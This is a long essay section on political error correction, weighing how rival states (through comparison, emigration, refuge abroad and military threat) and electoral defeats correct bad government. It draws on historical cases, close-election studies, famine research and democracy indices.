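Suppose the hungry district in the harvest story lies on a river, and farmers on the far bank, in another country, had the same rain. If those farmers' granaries are full, the weather cannot explain the hunger, and villagers who had blamed a bad season may begin to suspect the grain levy. AdamSmithWorks' *Institutional Competition and the Scottish Enlightenment* (2020) uses the economist Roland Vaubel's term "yardstick competition" for this process, in which people learn from the differences between governments and want to do better than their neighbours. By looking across the border, people can notice the error and see an alternative that already works.

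A rival state's example can help correct a political error only if news of it crosses the border and the two states are alike in most respects but differ in policy. If the rival also has better soil, officials can attribute its success to the soil. Someone also has to be able to act on the comparison. Most East Germans could see how people lived in West Germany by watching its television, but their rulers stayed in power until 1989.

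Comparison also requires someone to have invented the better policy. Hume thought the civilised monarchies of his day had borrowed their laws and methods of government from free states, and that a pure despotism could never have developed them on its own. If he was right, rival states on a continent ruled entirely by despots would have had little to learn from one another.

### Exit

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two responses to a firm or government that is getting worse. People can complain, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Carson's *Exit and Voice* uses "exit" for escaping a government either by moving away or by getting round its rules. This section is about people and money that cross a border.

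Exit can reveal facts that officials would prefer to hide. In the harvest story, the state takes 600 tonnes from a district that grows 1,000. If half the farmers leave and the harvest falls to 500, the ministry cannot collect the full 600, whatever the governor reports. It can no longer believe there is a glut, though it may still mistake the shortfall for theft.

Governments also risk losing people and capital when they govern badly. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that an owner of capital is "a citizen of the world" who will move his money out of a country where officials pry into his affairs in order to tax him. He said this was why governments that tried to tax income from capital had settled for loose estimates. Two years later, the French minister Turgot predicted that the asylum America offered to the oppressed would force European governments to become just and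 enlightened, because it would be so easy to leave. On his account, rulers would reform if they believed people might leave, even if few did.

Whether competition among states corrects a government depends on who can leave and whether the ruler minds losing them. A government that fears Smith's merchant will move his money may tax peasants more instead, because they cannot move their fields. Some rulers accept the loss. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, roughly 200,000 Protestants left, many of them skilled workers, and the French crown did not restore Protestants' basic civil rights until 1787. A dictator may even welcome departures, because the first people to leave may be, as Hirschman worried, those who would have complained most effectively.

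### Refuge

Exit saves the people who leave, and refuge abroad can also save an idea, which may later return to the country that suppressed it. Mokyr's argument about coordination mainly concerns this second effect. A book can be destroyed only if every ruler whose printers could produce it wants it destroyed.

A book is much more likely to escape a ban somewhere if many states decide independently than if one empire decides for all of them. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that each of ten states has an 80 per cent chance of banning a book. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten ban it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent, so the book has an 89 per cent chance of surviving somewhere. Under a single empire that is equally likely to ban it, the book has a 20 per cent chance. The chance also falls to 20 per cent if all ten states take their orders from one church, because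 their decisions are then no longer independent.

Galileo benefited from this. Smugglers took his manuscripts and banned books out of Italy, and printers published the *Discorsi* in Leiden in 1638 and reissued the *Dialogo* in Strasbourg. In 1723 the king of Prussia gave the philosopher Christian Wolff forty-eight hours to leave the country or hang. Wolff found a post at Marburg, in another German state. Without that refuge Prussia would have lost him for good, but he did not receive an invitation to return until the next king took the throne in 1740.

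An exile's books still have to reach readers at home, and the exile's family may be punished for them. Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant, published a book from Rotterdam that the authorities in Paris had the hangman burn, which publicized it. His brother died in a French prison, reputedly jailed because the authorities could not reach Bayle himself.

Mokyr tried to measure this mobility with data on 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750. Those born between 1500 and 1550 moved 4.8 times on average, and those born between 1600 and 1700 about 3.3 times. He had expected a fall, because thinkers had less need to flee as rulers stopped persecuting them. But scholars also moved for teachers and for jobs, and the data do not separate these reasons, so the fall is consistent with his theory but only weak evidence for it.

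### Threat

A badly run state may lose a war, or its rulers may reform it because they fear losing one. Immanuel Kant explained in 1784 how this could favour liberty. A ruler who stops citizens from seeking prosperity in their own way damages trade, which weakens the state against its rivals. Ambitious rulers should therefore loosen restrictions out of self-interest.

Peter the Great is the usual example of a ruler who learned under pressure. He toured western Europe in 1697 and 1698 to study its crafts and government, then lost badly to a smaller Swedish army at Narva in 1700. By 1721 he had rebuilt his forces and won the war. Dunbar admired him but noticed that the reforms reached only a few parts of so large a country, while the new standing army carried the tsar's commands into the remotest provinces. Peter had corrected Russia's military weakness, but his subjects were no better able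 to remove him. Threats can also prompt reform in a democracy. Mokyr mentions the American alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, which led Congress to spend much more on science education.

Kant's argument works only where liberty makes a state stronger, because the threat of war discourages only errors that weaken a state. If a government takes too much grain, its conscripts may go hungry, and its generals will report the problem. But a government may lose no military strength by persecuting a small minority, and it may gain some by working prisoners to death in arms factories. The threat of war can therefore encourage errors of value.

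### Sealed borders and shared errors

The four channels serve different steps of correction, and none of them covers all five.

| Channel | Steps it serves | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Noticing the error; finding an alternative | News from a similar place with a different policy |
| Exit | Making the error heard; pressing for a change of policy | A country that will admit the leavers, and a ruler who needs them |
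| Refuge | Making the error heard; keeping an alternative alive | A state that disagrees with the censor, and a way back |
| Threat | Making rulers listen; removing a ruler or policy | An error that weakens the state, and a rival able to exploit it |

The fifth step is being able to repeat the process. The tradition relies on rival states for this, because they will still be there after the next mistake, whatever has happened to the country's own constitution. This is true only as long as the rivals stay independent.

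A ruler can block most of the correction that comes from rival states by sealing the border. People then have no foreign news against which to judge their own government, and they cannot leave or take refuge abroad. A sealed border does not remove the threat of invasion, but it makes that threat less likely to prompt reform in time, because a ruler must know how strong his neighbours have become, and people in a sealed country are badly placed to find out. Japan's rulers restricted contact with foreigners for more than two centuries and had some warning through Dutch traders, yet they were unable to resist when American warships arrived in 1853. A country sealed more tightly than Japan may not learn that it is weak until it is defeated.

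An error that every state shares is even harder to correct. Hume's example was the medieval Catholic Church, which he called one large state within itself. While it dominated learning, the schools of every kingdom taught the same version of Aristotle, despite Europe's many borders. The Spanish theologian Michael Servetus ran into the same problem in 1553. He escaped from a Catholic prison in France, where he faced death for heresy, and went to Protestant Geneva, where the authorities burned him for heresy too.

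Hume's favourite example has this weakness too. The Greek cities competed in sculpture, philosophy and war, and their rivalry gave them plenty of reasons to improve their fleets. It gave them no reason to abolish slavery, because they all kept slaves. A citizen looking across the border saw slavery there as well, and a slave who fled to the next city would probably remain a slave.

### When the machinery at home has failed

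Despite these limits, correction from outside has one advantage over Popper's institutions, because it can work on a closed state. Elections and courts correct errors only while they function, and the rulers who most need correcting are the most likely to have disabled them. Gibbon's tyrant faces no resistance "either in his own breast, or in his people", but he is still not quite free to do as he likes, since presses abroad can print without his permission.

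Athens is a good example. After Sparta won the Peloponnesian War in 404 BC, it put thirty oligarchs in charge of the city. Many democrats fled, some to Thebes, which sheltered them although it had been Sparta's ally. A small band of exiles set out from there, and by the end of 403 the democrats had fought their way back into power. The oligarchs controlled every Athenian institution, so none of these could have removed them. However, it was also a foreign rival that had imposed the oligarchy.

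Popper could accept all this and still prefer his own criterion. The Athenians recovered their democracy by fighting, and he was asking how to avoid fighting. His point that a tyrant can withdraw his favours at will also applies to concessions made under foreign pressure. A ruler who cuts a tax to keep merchants from leaving can raise it again once they have nowhere to go. Outside pressure may well correct a closed state's policy, but the next correction will again depend on the ruler's calculations.

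### A right to leave

Some writers want to combine the two approaches. They belong to a small movement for "competitive governance", which wants many more governments to compete for residents. Thousand Nations' *Karl Popper and the Really, Really Open Society* (2012) takes up a question from Popper's student W. W. Bartley, who asked how to arrange our institutions so that every belief and practice faces as much criticism as possible, and applies it to political systems. Popper exposed rulers and policies to criticism within a nation state, and the writer wants to extend this to the nation state itself by letting people choose among a great many states.

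This version keeps Deutsch's standard and adds a second test of how easily people can escape a bad policy. The post does not propose abolishing voting or free speech. It argues that democracies have their own rigidities, and cites America's war on drugs as a costly policy that has lasted for decades.

Voters gain little by studying a policy closely, but a family choosing where to live will get the government it chooses, so it has a strong reason to find out about the schools. Migration also provides evidence of a government's failures. If a province loses a tenth of its people, its government will find the loss hard to explain away.

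But a right to leave is of little use without a right to enter somewhere else, which the movement's writers cannot guarantee. People who are old, poor or attached to their families will mostly stay. It is also unclear who would protect a thousand small nations from a large one. If one state conquered the rest, their inhabitants would lose the right to leave when they most needed it.

### Would provinces do as well?

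If the benefit comes from having many governments, a single country with many provincial governments could perhaps provide it. The Future of Freedom Foundation argues that a truly federal system lets more people get the policies they want, because they can move between its parts. People can compare provinces and leave one for another, and both are easier than with foreign states because the language is often the same and nobody needs a visa. Provinces can sometimes offer refuge too. They lack only the threat of war, which most people would gladly do without.

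However, provinces offer no alternative to the central government's own policies, because the federal currency and army are the same in every province. The National Constitution Center's *The Libertarian Report* observes that nobody can escape a federal policy "short of leaving the country entirely".

The central government may also override the differences between provinces that make them useful. Before the American Civil War, people who escaped from slavery in the South could find some safety in the free states. In 1850 Congress passed a law that required officials and citizens in those states to help slaveholders recapture them. Boston became much less safe, and thousands of people went on to Canada, where Congress had no power. Many people in Boston hated the law, but Massachusetts belonged to a union that could overrule the state.

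Constitutions can make provincial autonomy harder to withdraw, but a government that has escaped its other constitutional limits will probably escape this one. Hitler's government abolished the parliaments of the German states by a law of January 1934, a year after he took office. It had no such legal power over an independent state like Switzerland, but it ended the independence of weaker neighbours by invading them. A state therefore needs enough strength or protection to resist its neighbours, as well as formal independence.

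The same test explains why old Germany was such a good place for refugees. Wolff moved from Halle to Marburg without leaving the Holy Roman Empire, which nominally included both towns. Volckart's *Institutional Competition* treats the political authorities of pre-modern Germany as competitors, much as others treat independent countries. They could compete because the emperor was too weak to make them all do the same thing. A province with that much independence is nearly as useful as a foreign state, but a central government that grows strong enough to overrule it can end the competition.

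## Does voting governments out correct errors?

Countries have held several thousand national elections since 1945, and in some of them the government survived or fell by very few votes. These close elections are probably the best evidence on whether removing a government improves anything, because they are close to a controlled experiment.

### Narrow defeats and narrow wins

Governments tend to lose in bad times, and bad times often end on their own, so a new government may get credit for a recovery it did not cause. Simply comparing countries that changed governments with countries that did not would therefore mislead. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2025) reduces this problem by concentrating on close elections. When a government wins or loses by a single percentage point, rain in a few cities or a late scandal could have reversed the result. A large group of narrow losers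 should therefore resemble a large group of narrow winners in all conditions before the vote, including the state of the economy. If their countries then diverge, the change of government is the likely cause.

Marx and his co-authors gathered 3,985 presidential and parliamentary elections from 1946 to 2018, and could use 2,488 of them, from 201 countries. For each outcome they took the average over the four years after the vote and subtracted the value in the year before it. They then fitted this equation:

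ΔY = α + β₁X + β₂XT + γT + ε

ΔY is the change in the outcome. X is the challenger's margin of victory, which is negative if the incumbent won, and T is 1 if the incumbent lost and 0 otherwise. The two terms containing X let the outcome vary gradually with the margin, with a different slope on each side of zero, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. γ is the jump at an exact tie, which estimates the effect of defeating the incumbent. For the combined index, the estimate comes from about 860 elections within roughly 14 points of a tie.

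| Outcome | Improvement after a narrow defeat (standard deviations) | Significant at the 5 per cent level? |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.43 | Yes |
| Trade as a share of GDP | 0.25 | Yes |
| Unemployment | 0.22 | No |
| Human development | 0.20 | No |
| Quality of democracy | 0.19 | Yes |
| Growth in GDP per head | 0.04 | No |
| Combined index | 0.28 | Yes |

A standard deviation here measures how much these changes usually vary between elections. The gains start small and increase until about the third year. Growth hardly changes, so these figures don't support the idea that a change of government makes a country rich.

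The inflation results bear most directly on whether voting governments out corrects errors. A government's narrow defeat reduced inflation by 0.92 standard deviations where it had been high before the vote, but made almost no difference where it had been low. Unemployment followed the same pattern, so new governments seem to have improved what was going wrong. High inflation often falls anyway, but it would also do so under re-elected governments, so this cannot easily explain the difference between new and re-elected governments.

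It is less clear why. The new leaders do not appear to be more able, at least judging by later election results, and challengers who had recently been in government did about as well as newcomers. Perceived corruption did fall, and kept falling over the term. Marx and colleagues think new leaders work harder because they still have a reputation to build, while leaders who have just narrowly won re-election may have less to gain and may have learned how to profit from the job.

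The study is evidence that removing governments helps, but only weak evidence that voters know which ones to remove, because a nearly tied election could easily have gone the other way. Popper's argument requires only that removal helps. Even so, a lottery might not work as well as an election, because new leaders have a reason to impress voters only if they think voters are paying attention.

There are several reasons for caution. Incumbents might steal close elections, which would give them more narrow wins than narrow defeats. Marx and his co-authors found no such pattern overall, but did find one among elections that experts had rated as unfair. Dropping those elections left the main result intact. The experts who score democracy may also rate a country more highly simply because its government lost. Close elections also happen mostly in democracies, so the result may not hold elsewhere.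 When Marx and his co-authors extended the analysis to challengers who won by up to ten points, the gain in the combined index shrank to between 0.16 and 0.18.

The outcomes are also national averages, so a government's score would rise if it reduced inflation and expanded trade while persecuting a small minority. The study therefore provides some evidence about errors of fact and method, but almost none about errors of value.

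### Leaders who died in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident after the Second World War, at times unrelated to the economy. Because a successor could be better or worse than the dead leader, they tested whether economic growth changed in either direction by more than it normally would from one five-year period to the next. They found that it did under autocrats, but found no reliable change in democracies.

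Individual leaders therefore seem to matter most where voters cannot remove them. The finding for democracies also fits the near-zero effect of electoral defeats on growth, although the two studies test different things. When an elected leader dies, a colleague from the same party usually takes over and continues much the same programme, whereas an election defeat brings in people who have spent years criticising it.

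Leaders' deaths in office make good natural experiments, but they are rare. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) combines 25 such deaths with 42 close election defeats to study shifts in foreign policy. The timing of the deaths is more plausibly accidental, but they predict those shifts much more weakly than the election defeats do.

### Democracy and growth

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 to estimate the effect of becoming democratic. They found that it makes a country's GDP per head about 20 per cent higher 25 years later than it would otherwise have been. They controlled for each country's recent GDP because dictatorships often fall during slumps, after which growth would have picked up anyway. They got similar results using regional waves, in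 which countries democratise because their neighbours have. This second method works only if a neighbour's democratisation has no other effect on growth that the controls miss, such as through more trade across the border.

Not everyone accepts the result. José Ruiz Pozuelo, Amy Slipowitz and Guillermo Vuletin (2016) surveyed 165 country experts about why each transition happened. When they kept only the transitions that economic turmoil had not caused, the growth effect disappeared. Their method relies on the experts' memories and theories, but the disagreement shows that the estimated growth effect depends heavily on why the transitions happened.

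Even if the 20 per cent figure is right, it covers everything that comes with becoming a democracy, which may include better schools and freer courts. The threat of dismissal may also lead governments to correct many errors without losing an election. A comparison of narrow winners with narrow losers cannot detect this, because both groups faced the same threat before the vote. *Electoral Turnovers* may therefore understate the effect of elections.

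### Famine and a free press

The best-known example of how the threat of being voted out affects governments is Sen's claim that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. His main case is India. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed two to three million people, and independent India has had severe droughts but no famine on that scale. Sen's explanation is that newspapers report hunger early, and a government that must face voters and an opposition has a strong incentive to act on the reports.

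The claim is hard to test across countries, because democracies are mostly richer and famines are rare. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) therefore compared 16 Indian states, all under the same national constitution, between 1958 and 1992. When harvests failed or floods came, state governments distributed more food and relief where more people read newspapers and where elections were more competitive. A 1 per cent higher newspaper circulation was associated with about 2.4 per cent more public food distribution. This pattern is what Sen's theory predicts, but newspaper readers may also be better organised in other ways, so the press may not explain all of the difference.

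Malawi is the awkward case for Sen's claim because it had an elected government in 2002, when hunger killed between several hundred and a few thousand people after officials had sold off the grain reserve. A defender of Sen can say that this was not a "substantial" famine, but the claim becomes less interesting each time its defenders raise the threshold. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer (2009) make the more modest argument that famine deaths should be lower in democracies but still possible, especially when hunger affects a small share of the population whose votes the government can do without.

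Sen himself pointed out a larger weakness, which is that elections help most with errors that look like emergencies. He and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate was so far above China's that the extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's great famine every eight years or so. Indian newspapers and voters reacted quickly to famine but slowly to the much larger number of deaths from routine poverty and disease.

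### Voters who blame the wrong people

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), argue that voters often punish governments for things outside their control. Their most famous example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. They estimate that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote that November by about three percentage points in the state's beach counties, and by around ten in two beach towns. They also estimate that 2.8 million Americans voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too wet or too dry. If they are right, the fear of dismissal is a poor incentive, since voters may dismiss even a government that governs well.

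Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) tested the shark claim using every recorded fatal shark attack in American history and county results of presidential elections from 1872 to 2012. They found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect shrank when they chose different comparison counties or corrected for changes in town boundaries. When they ran the same analysis on places and years without shark attacks, they fairly often found effects as large as the original. Achen and Bartels defended their analysis in a reply, but the shark attacks no longer look like strong evidence.

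The evidence on natural disasters is better but mixed. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) finds that a disaster in the quarter before the vote is associated with a larger margin for the incumbent. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg (2018) showed that a rational voter could change her mind after a flood, because it reveals whether the government had maintained the levees.

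More worryingly, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. These voters were responding to something the government really did, but they still gave it an incentive to wait for disasters instead of preparing for them.

*Electoral Turnovers* tests how much misplaced blame matters. Challengers did about two points better when world oil prices, which few governments can influence, had recently moved against the country. Even in elections held under these conditions, a narrow defeat for the government improved the combined index by between 0.13 and 0.19 standard deviations. Some of those governments probably lost because of bad luck, but their countries still tended to benefit from the change.

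### Coalitions and blame

Popper thought coalition government led to "the decay of responsibility". This could mean that voters cannot tell whom to blame, or that they can tell but fail to remove the government.

He was largely right on the first point. G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten (1993) studied elections in 19 industrial democracies between 1969 and 1988. They found that governments lost votes over a poor economy where one party was clearly in charge, but that the economy had much less effect where power was divided. Sara Hobolt, James Tilley and Susan Banducci (2013) found, using surveys from across Europe, that the unity of the government mattered more than the formal division of powers. Voters may therefore find it easier to hold a disciplined coalition responsible than a divided single-party government.

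People also have ways of working out who is responsible for a group's decision. Raymond Duch, Wojtek Przepiorka and Randolph Stevenson (2015) ran laboratory experiments in which a small group voted on how to divide money and the recipients could then punish individual members. After an unfair division, recipients mostly punished the member who had proposed it and the member who held the most votes. Voters who treat a coalition this way will blame the prime minister's party more than its smaller partners.

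Marx and his co-authors find that in parliamentary elections that determine who governs, narrowly losing first place raises by 38 percentage points the chance that the party in power changes. When they add presidential elections, the increase is 62 points. So a governing party that slips to second place quite often stays in power, as Popper feared. These figures combine countries with plurality voting and countries with proportional representation, so they do not show how much of the problem comes from the voting system.

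The largest party can also lose power. In Denmark's 2011 election, the prime minister's party, Venstre, won 26.3 per cent of the seats and the Social Democrats won 24.6 per cent. Venstre still lost power because the Social Democrats and their allies together had more seats than Venstre and its allies. Danish parties usually announce before the vote whom they will support as prime minister, so voters knew how to remove the government and did so. Popper's objection applies much better to countries where parties choose their partners after the vote.

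A narrow defeat in a presidential election improved the combined index by 0.37 standard deviations, and a change in which party came first in a parliamentary election improved it by 0.22. The difference could easily be due to chance. None of these studies tests Popper's more interesting claim, that a defeated party in a two-party system thinks harder about what it got wrong.

### Sugar

New governments change policy, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on performance. When incumbents narrowly lost, government spending, taxes and debt moved further from their earlier levels than when incumbents narrowly won, by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure. The result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the changes went in no consistent direction.

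Some policies survive every change of government. Since a 1981 farm law, the United States has kept its sugar price above the world price, mainly by guaranteeing producers a minimum price and limiting imports. The White House has changed parties six times since then, in 1993, 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025. But the programme is still in place, and Congress raised the guaranteed prices in 2025.

The US sugar programme has survived decades of criticism from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In 2023 the office estimated the programme's net cost to the economy at around a billion dollars a year. That is about three dollars for each American, too little to change anybody's vote. The few thousand farms that grow sugar have a great deal at stake, and they have support in both parties because cane grows in Florida and Louisiana and beet in Minnesota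 and North Dakota. A voter who wants to abolish the programme therefore usually has no party to vote for.

The economist Mancur Olson thought that stable societies slowly accumulate groups of this kind, which protect their own incomes at everyone else's expense. Marx and colleagues suggest that changes of government may break up some of these alliances, though the sugar growers have survived six such changes. Their programme is a small error compared with a famine, but an expensive or cruel policy could last for the same reasons. Deutsch's standard is how easily people can remove policies as well as leaders, and there is much less evidence that elections remove policies than that they remove leaders.

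### How many people can vote a government out?

Most people do not live in a country where they can reliably vote the government out. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to score countries on elections, courts, the press and much else. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) use these scores in *Democracy Report 2026* to estimate that 26 per cent of the world's population, or 2.2 billion people, lived in democracies at the end of 2025, down from 50 per cent in 2005. According to Our World in Data, the number of people in liberal democracies, where courts and parliaments also restrain the government effectively, fell from 1.2 billion in 2012 to 600 million.

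Much of the overall fall depends on where the experts draw the line between democracy and autocracy. V-Dem counts India as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections on terms too unfair to qualify as democratic. If India alone were counted as a democracy, the share of people living in democracies would rise from 26 to about 44 per cent. India's ruling party lost its parliamentary majority in 2024 and had to govern with partners, so voters there still have some power over it. Voters sometimes remove the government of an electoral autocracy, as Zambians did in 2021. The proportion of people who could vote their rulers out is therefore probably higher than a quarter, but in some countries nobody will know whether voters can do this until a government loses an election and either leaves or refuses to.

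Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) question whether the decline is real. They looked at more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers reply that modern rulers weaken democracy in ways that simple counts miss. Other indices agree with V-Dem's. El Periódico's *La democracia retrocede en el mundo* (2026) reports that the Bertelsmann Foundation classes 56 per cent of the 137 countries in its index as autocracies, and International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) describes declines in the credibility of elections. This confirmation is weaker than it appears, because Bertelsmann leaves out most long-established rich democracies and also relies on expert judgment, while International IDEA uses some of V-Dem's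 data.

Soldiers still overthrow governments, as they did in Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in 2023. In recent years, however, elected governments have more often made themselves hard to remove. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party used its control of Congress to replace the judges of the highest court. Bukele then won a second term in 2024, despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election, and in 2025 Congress abolished presidential term limits. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government removed checks on its power and restricted the press more gradually after taking office in 2010. V-Dem has counted Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018.

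Nord and colleagues list 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of the 28 no longer are. They conclude that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive. But their list covers only declines still under way, so it leaves out countries that have recovered, such as Mauritius after its 2024 election, and countries where the decline ended in a stable autocracy, such as Turkey. The true odds could be better or worse than 15 in 28.

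These governments usually leave elections in place but interfere with what voters can hear. Media censorship is the most common method, used in 32 of the 44 countries, followed by repression of civil society in 30. Governments also weaken the independence of the bodies that run elections. Delgado, in *Informe V-Dem 2026*, counts 25 countries where these bodies have become significantly less independent of the executive.

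An election can still stop the process if it comes early enough. Marx and his co-authors estimate that a narrow defeat lowers the chance of a sharp fall in the quality of democracy by 5.4 percentage points, though this result too is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Latinoamérica21's *Voting is no longer enough* credits Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's victory in Brazil in 2022 with reversing the decline under President Jair Bolsonaro. Bolsonaro lost by less than two percentage points, so he would have stayed in office if one voter in a hundred had switched to him.

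## Did competition among states correct errors?

Researchers can compare thousands of elections, but people who think rival states correct one another's errors rely mostly on a single case, Europe after the fall of Rome. They can't observe how Europe would have developed if the empire had survived, so they imagine it, compare Europe with other regions, or simulate the history on a computer.

### If someone had rebuilt the Roman Empire

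Scheidel begins by comparing the Roman and Han Chinese empires, which were growing more alike in the first centuries AD. Both used taxes to pay for professional officials and standing armies. After both empires fell, the Sui dynasty reunited China in the sixth century, but nobody reunited Europe. According to *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama 2021), Scheidel argues that the gradual disappearance of the Roman tax system in western Europe helps explain why kings there had to bargain with nobles, the Church and towns. Anyone who wanted to rebuild the empire would have had to overcome these groups as well as the other kings.

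Scheidel asks how much of history we would have to change for someone to build a lasting empire across Europe. He considers only the smallest change that could have been enough, and his argument does not rely on that change's knock-on effects. The emperor Justinian, who reconquered Italy and North Africa from Constantinople in the sixth century, perhaps had the best chance. But he never had enough soldiers to hold western Europe, and then plague struck. A lasting Arab, Frankish or German empire would have required bigger changes. The Mongols could beat European armies in the field, but they needed about ten horses for every man and could not have fed that many horses so far from the grasslands. When the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon later came close to dominating the continent, other states joined forces to stop them.

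Scheidel thinks a restored empire would have resembled Byzantium, the eastern half of the Roman Empire, which outlived the western half by almost a thousand years. Its rulers regulated the economy and managed the church, and it never adopted the parliaments, self-governing towns or public debts of medieval Europe. In an interview with Stanford News (2019), he said imperial monopolies brought peace and stability but tended to stifle experimentation and dissent.

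Koyama is convinced that a second European empire was unlikely and became more so over time. He is less sure about the consequences, writing that "we don't know 'how much it mattered'" that Europe stayed divided. He also warns that counterfactuals can depend heavily on their assumptions. The economist Robert Fogel calculated that railways had made little difference to American growth, but later economists relaxed one assumption in his model and found a much larger effect. Scheidel's argument has no explicit model, so it is even harder to see which assumptions it depends on.

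*Good Riddance to the Roman Empire*, Reason's review of Scheidel's book, objects that he underestimates the Habsburgs and the French Bourbons. Neither could have annexed all of Europe, but either might have become strong enough to dictate to the rest, which would have stifled new ideas in much the same way. The reviewer thinks Spain failed to defeat the Dutch rebels largely because of luck. The objection is serious because exiles need a state that can refuse a powerful neighbour's demands, and a nominally independent Dutch Republic that burned books whenever Spain asked would have given them little protection.

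### Why Europe stayed divided

The biologist and geographer Jared Diamond popularised the idea that mountains, forests and jagged coasts kept Europe from uniting. Critics replied that China is more mountainous. About a third of its traditional farming territory lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2020) built a computer model to test whether the location of the mountains could matter more than their extent.

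They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, roughly a day's walk. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs in five-year steps until AD 1500. Hexagons with better farmland fight more often, because they are more tempting to take. When two states fight over a border, the chance that the first one wins is

P = Y₁ / [(Y₁ + Y₂)(1 + R)]

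Y₁ and Y₂ are the total farm output of the two states, and R measures how much the terrain and climate hinder an attacker. Suppose a state with an output of 300 fights one with an output of 100. On easy ground R is 0, so the larger state wins 75 per cent of the time and the smaller one 25 per cent. In rugged mountains, where R might be 2, the larger state wins 25 per cent of the time, the smaller one wins about 8 per cent, and no land changes hands in the other two thirds of their wars. The winner takes one hexagon from the loser. Border hexagons can also break away, especially from states with long frontiers.

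Over 30 simulations, China almost always united and Europe almost never did. To measure unity, Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors squared each state's share of a region's hexagons and added the results, so a single state scores 1 and five equal states score 0.2. China passed 0.5 after about 300 steps, around AD 500, and came close to 1 by the end, while Europe was still at around 0.2. The large, flat and fertile plain of northern China gave whoever controlled it enough resources to conquer the rest. Europe had several smaller cores, with mountains or sea between many of them. The two regions united at the same pace only when the modellers both removed the obstacles and made all farmland equally productive.

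The model's results also differ from history in several places. It produces nothing like the Mongol Empire, and it does not produce the Roman Empire even with better Mediterranean farmland and a military advantage for Rome. The basic version creates large states where there were none, such as in Argentina, until the modellers adjust for the slow spread of maize. Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, pointed out that only one of 49 simulated unifications of China began near Xi'an, historically the most common starting point. In a later version that accounts for the grasslands to the north and the light soils of the north-west, unifications also begin in the area around Xi'an.

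Even a perfect version of the model would explain only why Europe stayed divided. An earlier draft, *Fractured-Land and Political Fragmentation* (2020), says that readers can accept its conclusion without believing that division made Europe rich. The model contains no policies or rulers, so it cannot represent political errors or their correction. It does suggest that Europe's rival states lasted long enough to be useful to one another mainly because they were difficult to conquer.

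Turchin thinks the grasslands mattered more than the mountains. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2014), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, turn a similar idea into a model of military threats. Before 1800, every major invasion of China came from the north, where nomads fought on horseback. Even Guangzhou, in the far south, was almost as close to the grasslands as Vienna was. Small states could not survive such a threat, so it favoured one large state that could send its armies north. Europe faced weaker threats from several directions, and a single capital would have struggled to respond to them all.

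The model built by Ko and his co-authors predicts that a united China would be cheaper to run in peacetime but more fragile in a crisis. Tax figures fit the first prediction. In 1750 European states collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person, and China collected about 12. The evidence on fragility is weaker. Ko and his co-authors report that between AD 0 and 1800 the variance of China's population was about five times Europe's. But China's population was also nearly twice as large on average, and variance rises with the square of size. As a share of the average population, the typical deviation was about 81 per cent in China and 66 per cent in Europe, a much smaller gap. Both figures also include long-run growth, which is not a sign of fragility.

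The individual disasters are more persuasive evidence than the variance. China's population fell by roughly 30 million, to about 75 million, during the thirteenth century, when the Mongols conquered it. If one government defends a whole region, its failure exposes everyone. Dividing a region among several states can therefore limit the damage from an error even if no state learns from its neighbours.

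Koyama co-wrote both models and reviewed Scheidel's book, which draws on Koyama's work and on Turchin's. The agreement among these works that geography kept Europe divided is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### The fleet that no other court could launch

Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming emperors of China sent seven huge fleets to the Indian Ocean under the admiral Zheng He. The first carried some 27,000 men, and later ones reached East Africa. The emperor who had started the voyages died in 1424. His son stopped them, his grandson sent one more fleet, and then the court ended them permanently. Scheidel, whom Koyama quotes, calls this "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making". The voyages were enormously expensive and brought no material benefit, and they ended when opinion at court changed.

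None of the four channels offered much help to anyone who thought the court was wrong to stop sending the fleets. No comparable state was still sending such fleets, so nobody could point to what China was missing. An officer who wanted to continue had no other Chinese court to take his charts to, and nearby Korea and Japan did not have nearly the means for such voyages. Threats from abroad worked against the navy. The Mongols were still dangerous enough to capture an emperor in 1449, so the Ming had good reason to spend on soldiers and walls in the north.

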